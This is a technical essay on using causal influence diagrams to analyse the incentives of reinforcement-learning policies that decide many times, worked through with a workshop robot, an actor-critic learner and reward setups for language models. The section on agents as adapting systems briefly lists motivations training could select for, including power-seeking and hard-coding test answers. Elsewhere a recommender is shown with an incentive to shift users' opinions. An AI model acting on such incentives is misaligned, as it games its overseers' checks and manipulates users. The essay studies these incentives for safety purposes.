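# Representing one learned policy's many decisions in causal influence diagrams

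## Influence diagrams, incentives and the difficulty of repeated decisions

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for things that can vary, such as the weather, a choice or a payoff, and its arrows show which of them affect which others. Decision analysts first used influence diagrams to help people choose well. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead used them to study machine-learning systems. They drew a system's situation and identified from the graph what a system trained to do well there would have reason to find out or influence. They call such reasons incentives. The method requires a correct graph of what affects what, but not exact probabilities or knowledge of the system's inner workings.

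Most of the proven rules for reading incentives from a graph cover an agent that decides once. A policy trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward) acts many times, and a modeller can draw it as one agent with many decisions, several agents with one decision each, or a single rule that applies at every step. The choice of diagram sometimes affects whether the system appears to have an incentive to change its surroundings.

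### Nodes, decision rules and policies

Chance nodes (circles) describe the environment, decision nodes (squares) represent an agent's choices, and utility nodes (diamonds) hold the payoffs the agent tries to maximize. An arrow into a chance or utility node stands for causal influence, meaning that intervening to change the variable at the tail might change the one at the head. Arrows into a decision node instead represent information, and the agent decides knowing only the values at their tails. The arrows never form a loop. The parents of $X$ are the nodes with an arrow into $X$, and its descendants are the nodes reachable from $X$ by following arrows forward.

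Besides the graph, a full model gives, for every chance and utility node, the probability of each value given the values of the node's parents. It gives no such probabilities for decision nodes, because the agent supplies them. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) defines a decision rule for a decision $D$ as a distribution $\pi_D(d \mid \mathbf{pa}_D)$ over the actions $d$, one for each combination $\mathbf{pa}_D$ of observed values. A policy is the collection of decision rules for all of one agent's decisions. The difference matters once an agent has two or more decisions. With a single decision the two are the same, and writers on incentives often say "policy" for both.

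The diagram, probabilities and policy together determine a joint distribution over all the variables. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the formalism in this form. The joint distribution determines the expected total utility $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$, where $\mathcal{U}$ is the sum of the agent's utility nodes. An optimal policy maximizes this expectation.

### d-separation

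An observation helps an agent only if it provides information the agent doesn't already have about a payoff the agent can still affect. D-separation is the standard way to check whether the paths in the graph allow this.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, illustrate causal graphs with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A burglar can set off an alarm, a small earthquake can set it off too, and the alarm makes the security company call:

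burglar → alarm ← earthquake, and alarm → call.

Whether a path between two variables carries information depends on the set $\mathbf{Z}$ of variables whose values one knows. The arrows along a path can point in either direction. The path burglar → alarm → call is a chain, and it carries information as long as the alarm is not in $\mathbf{Z}$. The call is evidence of a burglar, but someone who has already heard the alarm learns nothing more about the burglar from the call. If the alarm also woke a neighbour, then call ← alarm → neighbour would be a fork. Forks behave like chains, in that knowing the middle node blocks them.

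Colliders work in reverse. On the path burglar → alarm ← earthquake, two arrows meet at the alarm, and the path is closed until one learns something about the alarm. Learning of an earthquake therefore doesn't normally change the probability of a burglar, but it makes a burglar less likely if one knows the alarm is ringing, because the earthquake explains the noise. Knowing only that the company called also opens the path, because the call is a descendant of the alarm.

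The set $\mathbf{Z}$ d-separates $X$ from $Y$ if it blocks every path between them. If any path stays open, $X$ and $Y$ are d-connected given $\mathbf{Z}$. D-separated variables are independent given $\mathbf{Z}$ under every probability distribution that fits the graph, whereas d-connected variables may be dependent under only some of those distributions.

### Four incentives and their single-decision tests

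In an article for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues use the example of a man watering his lawn to explain four incentive concepts. Before deciding whether to run the sprinkler, Mr Jones reads the weather forecast and notices whether the newspaper has arrived. The weather affects the forecast and the grass, the sprinkler also affects the grass, and his utility depends on whether the grass is green.

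**Value of information** is the gain in the best attainable expected utility when a decision can observe a variable. For a variable $X$ that is not a descendant of the decision $D$, one compares the model with an arrow from $X$ to $D$ and the model without it:

$$\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}^{\,X\to D}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}]\;-\;\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}^{\,X\not\to D}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}].$$

van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, give about the simplest case there is. A fair coin $X$ lands, the agent names a side, and it earns 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. With a view of the coin it earns 1 for certain. Without one it earns 1/2 on average, so the value of information is 1/2.

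$X$ passes the graphical test if, after adding the arrow from $X$ to $D$ where it is missing, $X$ is d-connected to some utility node downstream of $D$, given $D$ and its other parents. The forecast passes because the path forecast ← weather → grass is a fork and Mr Jones does not observe the weather. The weather also passes, although he cannot see it. The newspaper fails, so it is a nonrequisite observation, meaning he loses nothing by ignoring it.

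A **response incentive** exists on $X$ if, under every optimal policy, forcing $X$ to some other value would change the action in at least some circumstances. The test is to delete the arrows from all nonrequisite observations into the decision, which gives the minimal reduction of the graph, and then look for a directed path from $X$ to $D$ (one that follows every arrow forward). In Mr Jones's case, weather and forecast also pass this test.

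A response incentive is different from value of information. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues describe a university that predicts applicants' grades from their high school, where race affects which school a student attends and the school affects the grade. Race has no value of information here, since the school already provides all the information about the grade that race could. Race does have a response incentive, because changing an applicant's race would change the school and therefore the prediction. If the university hides the school from the predictor, race has value of information because it would help predict the grade, but it has no response incentive because no path leads from it to the prediction.

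**Value of control** is positive if the agent could do better by also choosing how $X$ behaves. Formally, let $V(g)$ be the best expected utility that any policy attains when the function $g$ sets $X$ from its parents, and let $f$ be the function that actually does so. The condition is then

$$\max_{g} V(g) > V(f).$$

The test is whether the minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to a utility node. Mr Jones would gain from controlling the weather. He would also gain from controlling the forecast, because he could make it more accurate. The newspaper has no value of control because its only path to the grass goes through his decision, and the reduction has deleted the arrow from the newspaper to that decision.

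Mr Jones cannot in fact control the weather, and this limits what value of control can predict about behaviour. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, make the point with chess. A chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no means of bringing one about. They therefore proposed a narrower concept, which later papers call the **instrumental control incentive**. It is the agent's reason to influence a variable because its own decision can raise its utility through that variable. The formal definition uses a nested counterfactual. Let $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ be the utility that would result if $X$ took the value it would have had under action $d$, while everything else went on as if the agent had taken its actual action. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy, some decision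 context $\mathbf{pa}_D$ that can occur and some alternative action $d$ give

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_d}-\mathcal{U}\mid\mathbf{pa}_D\,]\neq 0.$$

One can picture the agent's decision as two copies, one that affects the world only through $X$ and one that affects it in every other way. If the first copy affects utility, the incentive exists.

This incentive has the easiest test to apply. $X$ must lie on a directed path $D \to \dots \to X \to \dots \to U$, and may be the endpoint $U$ itself. For Mr Jones, only the grass qualifies. For a system that recommends posts and earns reward from clicks, the user's opinions qualify, because posts shape opinions, which in turn affect clicks. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender instead for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the original user, which removes the path through opinions. The recommender may still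 shift opinions, but only as a side effect, which the definition excludes by design.

All four tests check whether a graph admits an incentive, meaning that at least one assignment of probabilities and payoffs to the graph produces it. If a variable fails a test, no assignment produces the incentive. If it passes, the incentive may still be absent in the case at hand. For example, if Mr Jones's forecaster predicts sunshine every day, the forecast still passes the test for value of information, but it is worth nothing to him. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues list this overestimation as a limitation, but they cite Christopher Meek's result that almost all probability distributions make d-connected variables dependent, and they expect something similar to hold for incentives. That is some reassurance for messy real systems, but less for tidy models with payoffs of 0 and 1, where exact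 ties are common. The graph also can't show how strong an incentive is or in which direction the agent would like to push the variable.

### The mechanised graph and strategic relevance

An ordinary diagram shows how a decision affects the world, but not that the agent chose its decision rule based on how the world works. This omission is serious when there are several decisions.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a mouse on a strip of three squares to show what an influence diagram leaves out. The mouse starts in the middle and chooses to step left or right ($D$). Its final position ($X$) is the side it chose with probability 0.75 and, because it can slip on ice, the opposite side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and finding it gives a utility ($U$) of 1. Going right finds the cheese with probability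 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30, so the mouse goes right. If the cheese were instead on the left with probability 0.9, a mouse that knew about the change would go left. The diagram $D \to X \to U$ is the same in both cases and does not record that the mouse's decision rule depends on where the cheese tends to be.

A mechanised graph records what each decision rule adapts to. It adds a node for each variable's mechanism, which is the decision rule for a decision node and the governing probabilities for a chance or utility node. Each mechanism node has an arrow into the variable it governs, and each decision rule also receives an arrow from every mechanism it adapts to. The mouse's graph gains three nodes, $\tilde{D}$, $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{U}$, with arrows $\tilde{X} \to \tilde{D}$ and $\tilde{U} \to \tilde{D}$. Unlike the original variables, mechanisms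 may form loops, as when two players each adapt to the other.

The extra nodes also separate two kinds of change that an ordinary diagram does not distinguish. If someone moves the cheese permanently, the mouse learns of the move over many trials and revises its rule. Hammond and colleagues call this a pre-policy intervention. They call it a post-policy intervention if someone moves the mouse in a single trial after learning has finished, when its rule can no longer change.

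Strategic relevance is the same idea of adaptation between two decision rules. The rule at $D'$ is strategically relevant to the rule at $D$ if changing the first can change which choice of the second is best. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch, who introduced the concept in 2003, also found a test for it on the graph, called s-reachability:

1. Add a new node $\Pi'$ to the original diagram, with a single arrow into $D'$. It stands for the decision rule at $D'$.
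2. Treat $D$ and the parents of $D$ as known.
3. Check whether $\Pi'$ is d-connected to any utility node that belongs to the agent deciding at $D$ and lies downstream of $D$. If it is, the rule at $D'$ is relevant to the rule at $D$ for some probabilities and payoffs. If it is not, it never is.

Everitt and colleagues point out in the 2019 paper that this amounts to a value-of-information test on the rule itself, which checks whether knowing the rule that governs $D'$ would help when deciding at $D$. Kenton and colleagues also apply the test to the mechanisms of chance and utility nodes, and under their assumptions it identifies exactly the arrows that run into a decision rule. In the mouse example, both $\tilde{X}$ and $\tilde{U}$ pass the test.

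### The workshop example

A robot works two shifts in a workshop. At the start of shift $t$ the workshop is in state $S_t$, which is 0 if the room has its standard layout and 1 if somebody or something has rearranged it. The robot then takes an action $D_t$: 0 is the ordinary method of working and 1 is a new method, which rearranges the room. The first shift begins in the standard layout, so $S_1 = 0$. The second begins in whatever layout the first action left behind, so $S_2 = D_1$. Unless a variant changes this, the robot sees the current layout before it acts. Each shift pays a reward $R(s,a)$ that depends on the state $s$ and the action $a$:

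| | Ordinary method ($a=0$) | New method ($a=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard layout ($s=0$) | 1 | 0 |
| Rearranged layout ($s=1$) | 0 | 3 |

The ordinary method works only in the standard room, where it earns a reward of 1, and the new method works only in the rearranged room, where it earns 3. Someone has to use the new method once in the standard room, and earn nothing, before anyone can earn the reward of 3.

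The example's graph has two decision nodes $D_1$ and $D_2$, two utility nodes $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the rewards, and two state nodes $S_1$ and $S_2$. Within each shift, the state has arrows into the decision and the reward, and the decision has an arrow into the reward. The only arrow between the shifts is $D_1 \to S_2$.

A safety engineer would want to know whether the robot has an incentive to control $S_2$, because a robot that rearranges the room to get more reward will keep looking for ways to rearrange it, while one that leaves a mess as a by-product of its work will not. The path $D_1 \to S_2 \to R_2$ shows only that such an incentive is possible. If the new method gave a reward of 1 in the rearranged room instead of 3, a robot that always picked the fitting method would get 1 in the second shift in either layout. It would then have no incentive to control $S_2$, even though the diagram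 would have the same arrows.

The payoffs in the table don't by themselves determine which value of $S_2$ the robot has a reason to bring about, because that also depends on the rule for the second shift. Suppose that both rewards count for the first decision. If the rule is to use the ordinary method whatever the room looks like, leaving the room alone earns 1 + 1 = 2 over the two shifts and rearranging it earns 0 + 0 = 0, so the robot has a reason to keep $S_2$ at 0. If the rule is to use whichever method fits, leaving the room alone still earns 2, but rearranging it earns 0 + 3 = 3, so the robot has a reason to make $S_2$ equal to 1.

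This is a numerical example of strategic relevance, which the s-reachability criterion lets us identify from the graph alone. A node $\Pi_2$ with an arrow into $D_2$ reaches $R_2$ along $\Pi_2 \to D_2 \to R_2$, and knowing $S_1$ and $D_1$ does not block that path, so the second rule is relevant to the first. The first rule is not relevant to the second, because a node $\Pi_1$ with an arrow into $D_1$ could reach $R_2$ only through the layout $S_2$. The robot observes $S_2$ before the second decision, so it doesn't need to know which rule produced it.

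The robot's incentives regarding $S_2$ therefore depend on whether, in the diagram, $R_2$ counts as a utility for the first decision and whether both decisions must use the same rule.

### Why the single-decision tests do not carry over

The definitions behind the single-decision tests make it hard to run them on $D_1$ and then on $D_2$, treating the other decision each time as part of the environment. Value of information compares the actual problem with one in which the agent sees more or less. Value of control and the instrumental control incentive likewise rest on a hypothetical change in what the agent can control. In a single-decision problem, only the agent's one rule adapts to the change. Everitt and colleagues ask in the working group's article why, when there are several decisions, the other policies would stay fixed. They make an exception only for the response incentive, which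 concerns changes that come after the agent has settled on its policy.

Ignoring the adaptation gives wrong answers even when a single agent makes every decision. van Merwijk and colleagues show this by adding a second decision to the coin game. At the first decision, the agent can look at the coin and report what it saw. At the second, it names the side, and it can use both the report and the coin itself. One optimal policy is to report the coin faithfully at the first decision and repeat the report at the second, which earns 1. If the agent can no longer see the coin at the first decision but still repeats the now worthless report at the second, the expected payoff drops to 1/2. Seeing the coin at the first decision then appears to be worth 1/2, as in the one-decision game. But an agent that knew of the change would look at the coin at the second decision and still earn 1, so the value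 of the first look is zero.

For value of information, the same authors prove a test that allows for such adaptation. The test applies when a single agent observes chance variables and has sufficient recall, meaning that strategic relevance among its decision rules has no cycles. They left instrumental control incentives, the kind at issue in the workshop, to future work.

Kenton and colleagues suggested that the old tests are still safe when no other mechanism can adapt to the hypothetical change in the test. Whether the robot meets this condition depends on how it was trained. If training could adjust what the robot does in the second shift, the second rule is one of the mechanisms that can adapt.

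## Establishing what training adjusts, and for which rewards

Before drawing the robot's decisions, a modeller has to find out which of them adapt, to what, and for which rewards. The workshop's layout and the payoff table aren't enough to determine this, because two robots could work the same shifts for the same payoffs but be trained differently, so that the second reward shapes the first action of only one of them.

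### Agents as systems that adapt

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm qualifies because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. Like the firm, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is well suited to an outcome, but it doesn't qualify because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

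A thermostat on its own is not an agent, because if someone converted the heater into a cooler, it would still switch the device on when the room is cold. Designers who knew about the conversion would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. Most trained policies would act differently only after retraining in the changed environment, so the training process usually qualifies as an agent, while the frozen policy, whose weights no longer change, usually does not.

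If the workshop robot has learned to rearrange the room and the owner then stops rewarding the new method, a frozen robot will keep rearranging it. Strictly, an incentive to control $S_2$ belongs to the process that chose the robot's rules. It helps predict the frozen robot's behaviour only to the extent that training found good rules.

It also leaves the robot's motives open. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, uses a causal graph to work out what reinforcement learning would select for in a coding agent. The agent's reward in each episode is the number of tests its code passes plus a reward model's score. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* lists several motivations that could do well under this selection. The agent might want reward itself, or it might want long-term power and seek reward to get it. It might also care about a mix of proxies, such as hard-coding the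 answers to tests. All of these motivations can produce the same behaviour in training.

The rule about frozen policies has exceptions. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out in *Agency from a causal perspective* that adaptation varies in degree and speed, and that language models can learn some things from their prompt. If a prompt explains that a command now deletes files instead of copying them, a frozen model may well stop using the command. A modeller can draw the explanation as another observation, which changes the decision rule's input but not the rule itself, or treat the model within that conversation as an agent that adapts. The distinction between frozen and adapting policies is even less clear for systems that keep learning after deployment. A comment exchange under *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests choosing a moment in deployment and modelling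 everything that shaped the system up to then.

### Testing by intervention

The definition suggests an experiment in which the experimenter changes how some part of the world works, retrains the system, and checks whether its decision rule changes. The change is a pre-policy intervention, so it has to hold in every training episode (one run of the task from start to finish). The experimenter keeps all other mechanisms fixed, including the other decision rules, and compares the decision rule that training converges to under each version of the one mechanism. If any two versions lead to different rules, the mechanised graph gets an arrow from that mechanism to the decision rule.

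Such an arrow shows that a rule adapts, but not what it adapts for. The mouse on the ice adapts both to how slippery the ice is and to where the cheese tends to be, although it only cares about cheese. To find what a rule adapts for, Kenton and colleagues cut a variable off from everything it directly affects, again in a way that training can respond to. Once the mouse's position has no effect on whether it finds cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice. It still adapts to changes in how its utility works, because the utility node has no further effects to cut. They call an arrow terminal if it remains after this cut but disappears when they cut off the effects of the decision itself. A terminal arrow runs from a utility's mechanism to the rule of a decision that serves that utility. Their algorithm uses these arrows to label decisions and utilities, and assigns those they connect to the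 same agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under strong assumptions. Agents must choose optimally in every situation and never switch between equally good rules for no reason. The experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its parents in any way. A trained network meets these conditions only approximately at best, and retraining it for every possible change would take a lot of computation, so the procedure is often more useful as a thought experiment.

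In the workshop, we can test whether $R_2$ counts for $D_1$ by fixing the second rule at using whichever method fits the room, lowering the second shift's reward of 3 to 1.5, and retraining the first decision. If training counts both rewards, rearranging the room now earns only 1.5 over the two shifts, less than the 2 from leaving it alone, so the first rule switches from the new method to the ordinary one. If training counts only $R_1$, the robot uses the ordinary method in the first shift before and after the change. A single changed rule is therefore enough to show that a link exists. Lowering the reward to 2.5 would not have changed the first rule in either case, since 2.5 is still more than 2, so a single unchanged rule is only weak evidence that there is no link.

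### Merging rounds of learning into one diagram

The mechanised graph contains no training history. Kenton and colleagues use a bandit algorithm to show how such a history produces arrows between mechanisms. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a reward. Suppose it plays two rounds, choosing arms $X^1$ and $X^2$ and receiving rewards $U^1$ and $U^2$. Each choice affects that round's reward. The rule for choosing the second arm, $\tilde{X}^2$, depends on the first arm chosen and the reward it gave. The mechanism $\tilde{U}^1$, which determines how much reward each arm gives, therefore influences the second rule along the path $\tilde{U}^1 \to U^1 \to \tilde{X}^2$.

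Two operations turn this into a single diagram:

1. Marginalise the first round. This removes $X^1$ and $U^1$ from the graph but keeps the influence that ran through them, so the path becomes a direct arrow $\tilde{U}^1 \to \tilde{X}^2$.
2. Merge the two rules into one node $\tilde{X}$ and the two reward mechanisms into one node $\tilde{U}$. Observing $\tilde{X}$ means observing the later rule, while intervening on it means setting the rule in both rounds.

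The remaining graph is $X \to U$, with a mechanism arrow $\tilde{U} \to \tilde{X}$. The mechanism arrow is terminal because $U$ has no children, so the diagram has one decision, $X$, made for one utility, $U$.

The rounds can merge because only the algorithm's memory connects them. The workshop's two shifts can't merge this way, because the first action changes the room in which the second shift begins, and a merged diagram could not include the arrow $D_1 \to S_2$. Many repetitions of the whole two-shift run can merge, however, and these repetitions produce an arrow from the mechanism of $R_2$ to the first rule.

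Even for the bandit, the merged diagram leaves out how an early choice helps the algorithm find out which arm gives the highest reward, because the diagram describes the rule that learning settles on. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) describes a similar limit of its own mechanised models. They represent rules that fit each other, but not the learning that leads to those rules, which can cycle when several agents learn at once.

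### The actor-critic example

A plausible diagram can easily hide an incentive, as it can for actor-critic algorithms, a common family of reinforcement-learning methods. The actor chooses actions, and the critic learns to predict the reward of each action. The actor learns from these predictions instead of from the reward. In the one-step version that Kenton and colleagues analyse, the actor picks an action $A$, which affects the state $S$, which determines the reward $R$. The critic's decision $Q$ is a list of predicted rewards, one for each action. The actor's utility is the predicted reward of the action it picks, $Y = Q(A)$, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of that prediction, $W = -(R-Y)^2$.

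The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a problem with this case in 2019. If we draw only the critic as an agent and treat the action as an ordinary chance node, which seems reasonable, then neither the state nor the reward lies on a directed path from $Q$ to $W$. The single-decision test therefore finds no instrumental control incentive on either. This is wrong, because the system as a whole learns to steer the state towards high reward.

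The intervention test reveals the mistake. Suppose action 1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.8 and action 0 with probability 0.2, and the expected reward is 0.9 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 0. An accurate critic scores action 1 at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and action 0 at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, so the actor picks action 1. The experimenter then swaps the effects of the two actions. If the critic can retrain, its scores swap too and the actor changes to action 0. If the experimenter holds the critic fixed, the actor stays with action 1, because its utility still consists of the old scores. The critic's rule therefore adapts to the state's mechanism, and the actor's rule adapts to the critic's. Both $A$ and $Q$ are decisions and they serve different utilities, so the correct diagram has two agents.

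That diagram is accurate, but it doesn't settle the safety question, because the test for instrumental control incentives applies only to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues write that a useful multi-agent concept would have to capture the actor and critic's joint influence on the state and the reward, but they don't develop one. They also offer a coarser diagram, $A \to S \to R$, which leaves out the critic and makes $R$ the utility of a single agent. In this diagram, both the state and the reward pass the test, as expected.

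Jørgensen and colleagues have since proved that the coarse diagram is legitimate. The critic's scores are most accurate when they equal the expected rewards, so an actor that follows those scores picks the action with the highest expected reward. The detailed and coarse models therefore predict the same actions and outcomes after any change to the mechanisms they share. The proof assumes that the critic adjusts to the change. If the critic stayed fixed, as in the second half of the swap experiment, the coarse model would wrongly predict that the actor adapts.

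The choice of variables can determine which part of a system appears to be the decision. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermometer made from a blueprint. In a model that includes the blueprint, the blueprint is a decision made to get correct readings. If the modeller leaves it out, the algorithm labels the thermometer as the decision. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that a system can appear to be an agent under one plausible choice of variables but not under another.

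### Dependent mechanisms and shared utilities

Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only when no mechanism except a decision rule has an incoming arrow. They reach this condition by re-examining the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks, where the single-decision test shows no incentive to change the user's opinions.

However, the ordinary diagram doesn't show how the designers obtained the predictions. If they fitted the predictor to past clicks, it reflects how people respond to recommendations. A change in how recommendations shift opinions would then change the predictor, and therefore the recommender's training reward. In the mechanised graph, a path runs from the opinions' mechanism through the utility's mechanism to the decision rule. The recommender adapts to how it influences people, which Kenton and colleagues take as a sign of goal-directed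 influence. If the designers derive the predictions without this dependence, the original conclusion holds. Both versions have the same ordinary diagram, so analysing a policy trained on a learned reward model requires knowing what data shaped that model.

The algorithm also cannot tell apart agents that share a utility, because it groups decisions by the utilities they serve. Kenton and colleagues give the example of an assistance game, in which a human knows what they want, a robot has to infer it from the human's actions, and both receive the same utility. The algorithm assigns the human's and the robot's decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues hope that a condition based on sufficient recall could separate such agents, but they have not worked one out.

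Whether two decisions belong to one agent or two can affect the outcome. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Both get 2 if they both choose 1, 1 if they both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent making both choices would pick 1 twice. Two agents that each respond best to the other can also both keep choosing 0, because neither gains by switching alone. When all decisions of a trained policy serve the same total reward, the algorithm would group them as one agent even if training could only improve their rules one at a time. The modeller has to find out separately whether training can revise the rules together.

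### Reading reward links from the training set-up

Reading the training code is usually cheaper than retraining the system. Policy-gradient methods, which include most reinforcement learning for language models, give each decision a score and make the chosen action more likely if the score is high. The utilities of a decision are the rewards that enter its score and that it can affect. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a standard score, the discounted return from step $t$:

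$$\hat{g}_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r_k.$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $T$ is the last step of the episode, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. The following table gives the score of the robot's first decision under different set-ups, with the second rule again fixed at using whichever method fits:

| Training set-up | Leave the room alone | Rearrange it |
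|---|---|---|
| One episode for both shifts, $\gamma = 1$ | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| One episode for both shifts, $\gamma = 0.4$ | 1 + 0.4 = 1.4 | 0 + 1.2 = 1.2 |
| New episode for each shift | 1 | 0 |
| Learned value $V$ in place of $R_2$, $\gamma = 1$ | 1 + $V(0)$ | 0 + $V(1)$ |

If each shift is its own episode, the score for $D_1$ excludes $R_2$, even if the room is still rearranged when the next episode begins. The arrow $D_1 \to S_2$ stays in the diagram, but $R_2$ is no longer a utility of $D_1$. Proposals to train on immediate reward alone rely on this exclusion.

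**Discounting.** Rearranging the room lowers the robot's reward by 1 in the first shift and adds a discounted $2\gamma$ in the second, so it raises the total only if $\gamma$ is above 1/2. But $R_2$ counts for $D_1$ whenever $\gamma$ is above 0, so the diagram is the same at $\gamma = 0.4$ as at $\gamma = 1$.

Discounting can strongly affect what language-model agents learn. *ProCredit* (2026) studies agents that work through a task in turns. An extra turn that leaves the state unchanged multiplies every later reward, including the final reward for success, by another factor of $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the shortest run in a group of attempts at the same task received the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of groups. The models trained with discounting used fewer turns and lost accuracy, mostly on medium and hard tasks.

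**Bootstrapped values.** Many algorithms use a learned estimate $V$ of the later rewards instead of waiting for them. The score for $D_1$ is then $R_1 + \gamma V(S_2)$, with $V(S_2)$ in place of $R_2$. If $V$ has learned from second shifts, $V(0)$ is 1 and $V(1)$ is 3, so with $\gamma = 1$ the scores are 2 and 3, the same as with the real rewards. This is the actor-critic structure again, in which the later reward affects the first rule through the critic. The link would be missing only if $V$ didn't learn from $R_2$, for example because it stayed at zero.

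*TRACE* (2026) bases a turn's credit on changes in estimated value over that turn and the next few. It also adds the final outcome's score to every turn's credit. Unless that term has zero weight, the outcome counts towards the first turn's credit however long the run is, so the cut-off after a few turns does not limit how far ahead training makes the agent look.

**Stopped gradients.** Programmers can stop a gradient by having the software treat a quantity as a constant when it computes an update. In the actor-critic example, the critic's accuracy depends on the action as well as on the scores. If both utilities could adjust both components, the actor would learn partly to choose actions whose reward the critic predicts well, and the critic would learn partly to give high scores. With the right gradients stopped, $Y$ adjusts only the actor and $W$ only the critic, as in the two-agent diagram.

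A stopped gradient doesn't always remove a reward link, though. Policy-gradient methods normally treat the score as a constant in the update, but training still adjusts the decision to increase it. When decisions share weights, updating one also changes the rules of the others, whichever rewards are in the updated decision's score.

### Predicting fixed text and learning from a whole run

The kinds of training a language model goes through differ sharply in which decisions affect which rewards. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) of an existing text. Each prediction is a decision whose utility is its accuracy on that token. The context for the next prediction comes from the text, whatever the model predicted, so no arrow leads from one prediction to the utility of a later one. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) draws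 supervised learning as an influence diagram of this type, in which the decision has no effect on the environment. It contrasts this with Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which actions change the state. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that, in influence diagrams generally, a variable that isn't downstream of any decision behaves the same under every policy.

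Summing the losses over the whole text creates no new links, because each prediction still affects only its own loss. When the trained model writes, its words become context for its next words, but pretraining never adjusted its predictions for their effect on later ones.

Reinforcement learning on a run's final reward does make that adjustment. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) distinguishes two versions. When a model reasons to a single answer, each token is an action, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the reward comes only at the end. When a model works over many turns, each complete response is an action. In both versions, every action changes the state in which later actions are taken and lies on a directed path to the final reward. The widely used algorithm GRPO scores a run by comparing its reward with those of other runs at the same task. It then applies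 that score to every turn and token of the run, as *How Much, Then Where* (2026) describes. If the workshop robot were trained this way on the sum of its two rewards, $R_2$ would be a utility of $D_1$ at full weight.

The second decision's score would include $R_1$ too, but this creates no incentive, because $R_1$ is already settled when the robot makes that decision. In a plain policy-gradient update, its average contribution is

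$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[R_1\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]=R_1\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=R_1\,\nabla 1=0.$$

The past reward makes individual updates noisier but doesn't push the rule in any direction.

Training on human preferences is closer to a single decision. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) formalizes it as a one-step process ($T = 1$, $\gamma = 1$). According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), many methods treat each prompt as an independent problem, like one round of a bandit. If the whole response is the action, there is only one decision and the single-decision tests apply directly. One can also draw the same training token by token, with hundreds of decisions and one reward at the end. In either diagram, the model has no incentive to influence the user's next message, because nothing after the response is scored.

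Some methods give different turns different utilities. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes one, MT-GRPO, for models that use tools over several turns. An early turn gets credit for its own result, such as the quality of a search, and for part of the final outcome. On this description, the reward for a good second search doesn't count for the first turn, even if the first search makes the second one easier. A diagram that gave one agent the sum of all the rewards would therefore show a possible incentive to use the first turn to earn a better search reward in the second, but training doesn't create that incentive.

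## Drawing every decision in one diagram for one agent

When training scores each of the robot's actions by the total reward that follows it, both decisions are optimised for the same total. The direct way to draw such a policy is an unrolled diagram, which shows each decision of the run as its own node and assigns them all to one agent. The workshop graph is already an unrolled diagram if $R_1$ and $R_2$ both belong to the agent that chooses $D_1$ and $D_2$. If training discounts later rewards, the modeller multiplies the payoffs in $R_2$ by $\gamma$.

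Unrolling gives each decision its own rule, so the robot may treat the standard layout one way in the first shift and another way in the second. The usual solution concept is an optimal policy, the best combination of rules. Anyone who uses it assumes that training can revise the rules together.

### What each decision remembers

An agent has perfect recall if, at every decision, it knows all its earlier actions and everything it observed before them. Decision analysts used to assume this and left the arrows that represent memory out of their diagrams. In *Efficient Value of Information Computation*, Shachter (2013, first published in 1999) calls this convention the no-forgetting principle. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has observed five variables by its third decision, but only one of them is useful at that point.

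*Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (Nilsson and Lauritzen, 2013; first published in 2000) uses limited-memory influence diagrams, in which an agent making a decision remembers only what has an arrow into that decision. In its example, a farmer raises pigs for four months before selling them. A vet tests each pig monthly for a disease and decides whether to treat it, but the farmer keeps no records of individual pigs. Each treatment decision therefore has an arrow from that month's test and none from earlier tests or treatments. Perfect recall would require adding arrows into each treatment decision from all earlier tests and treatment decisions.

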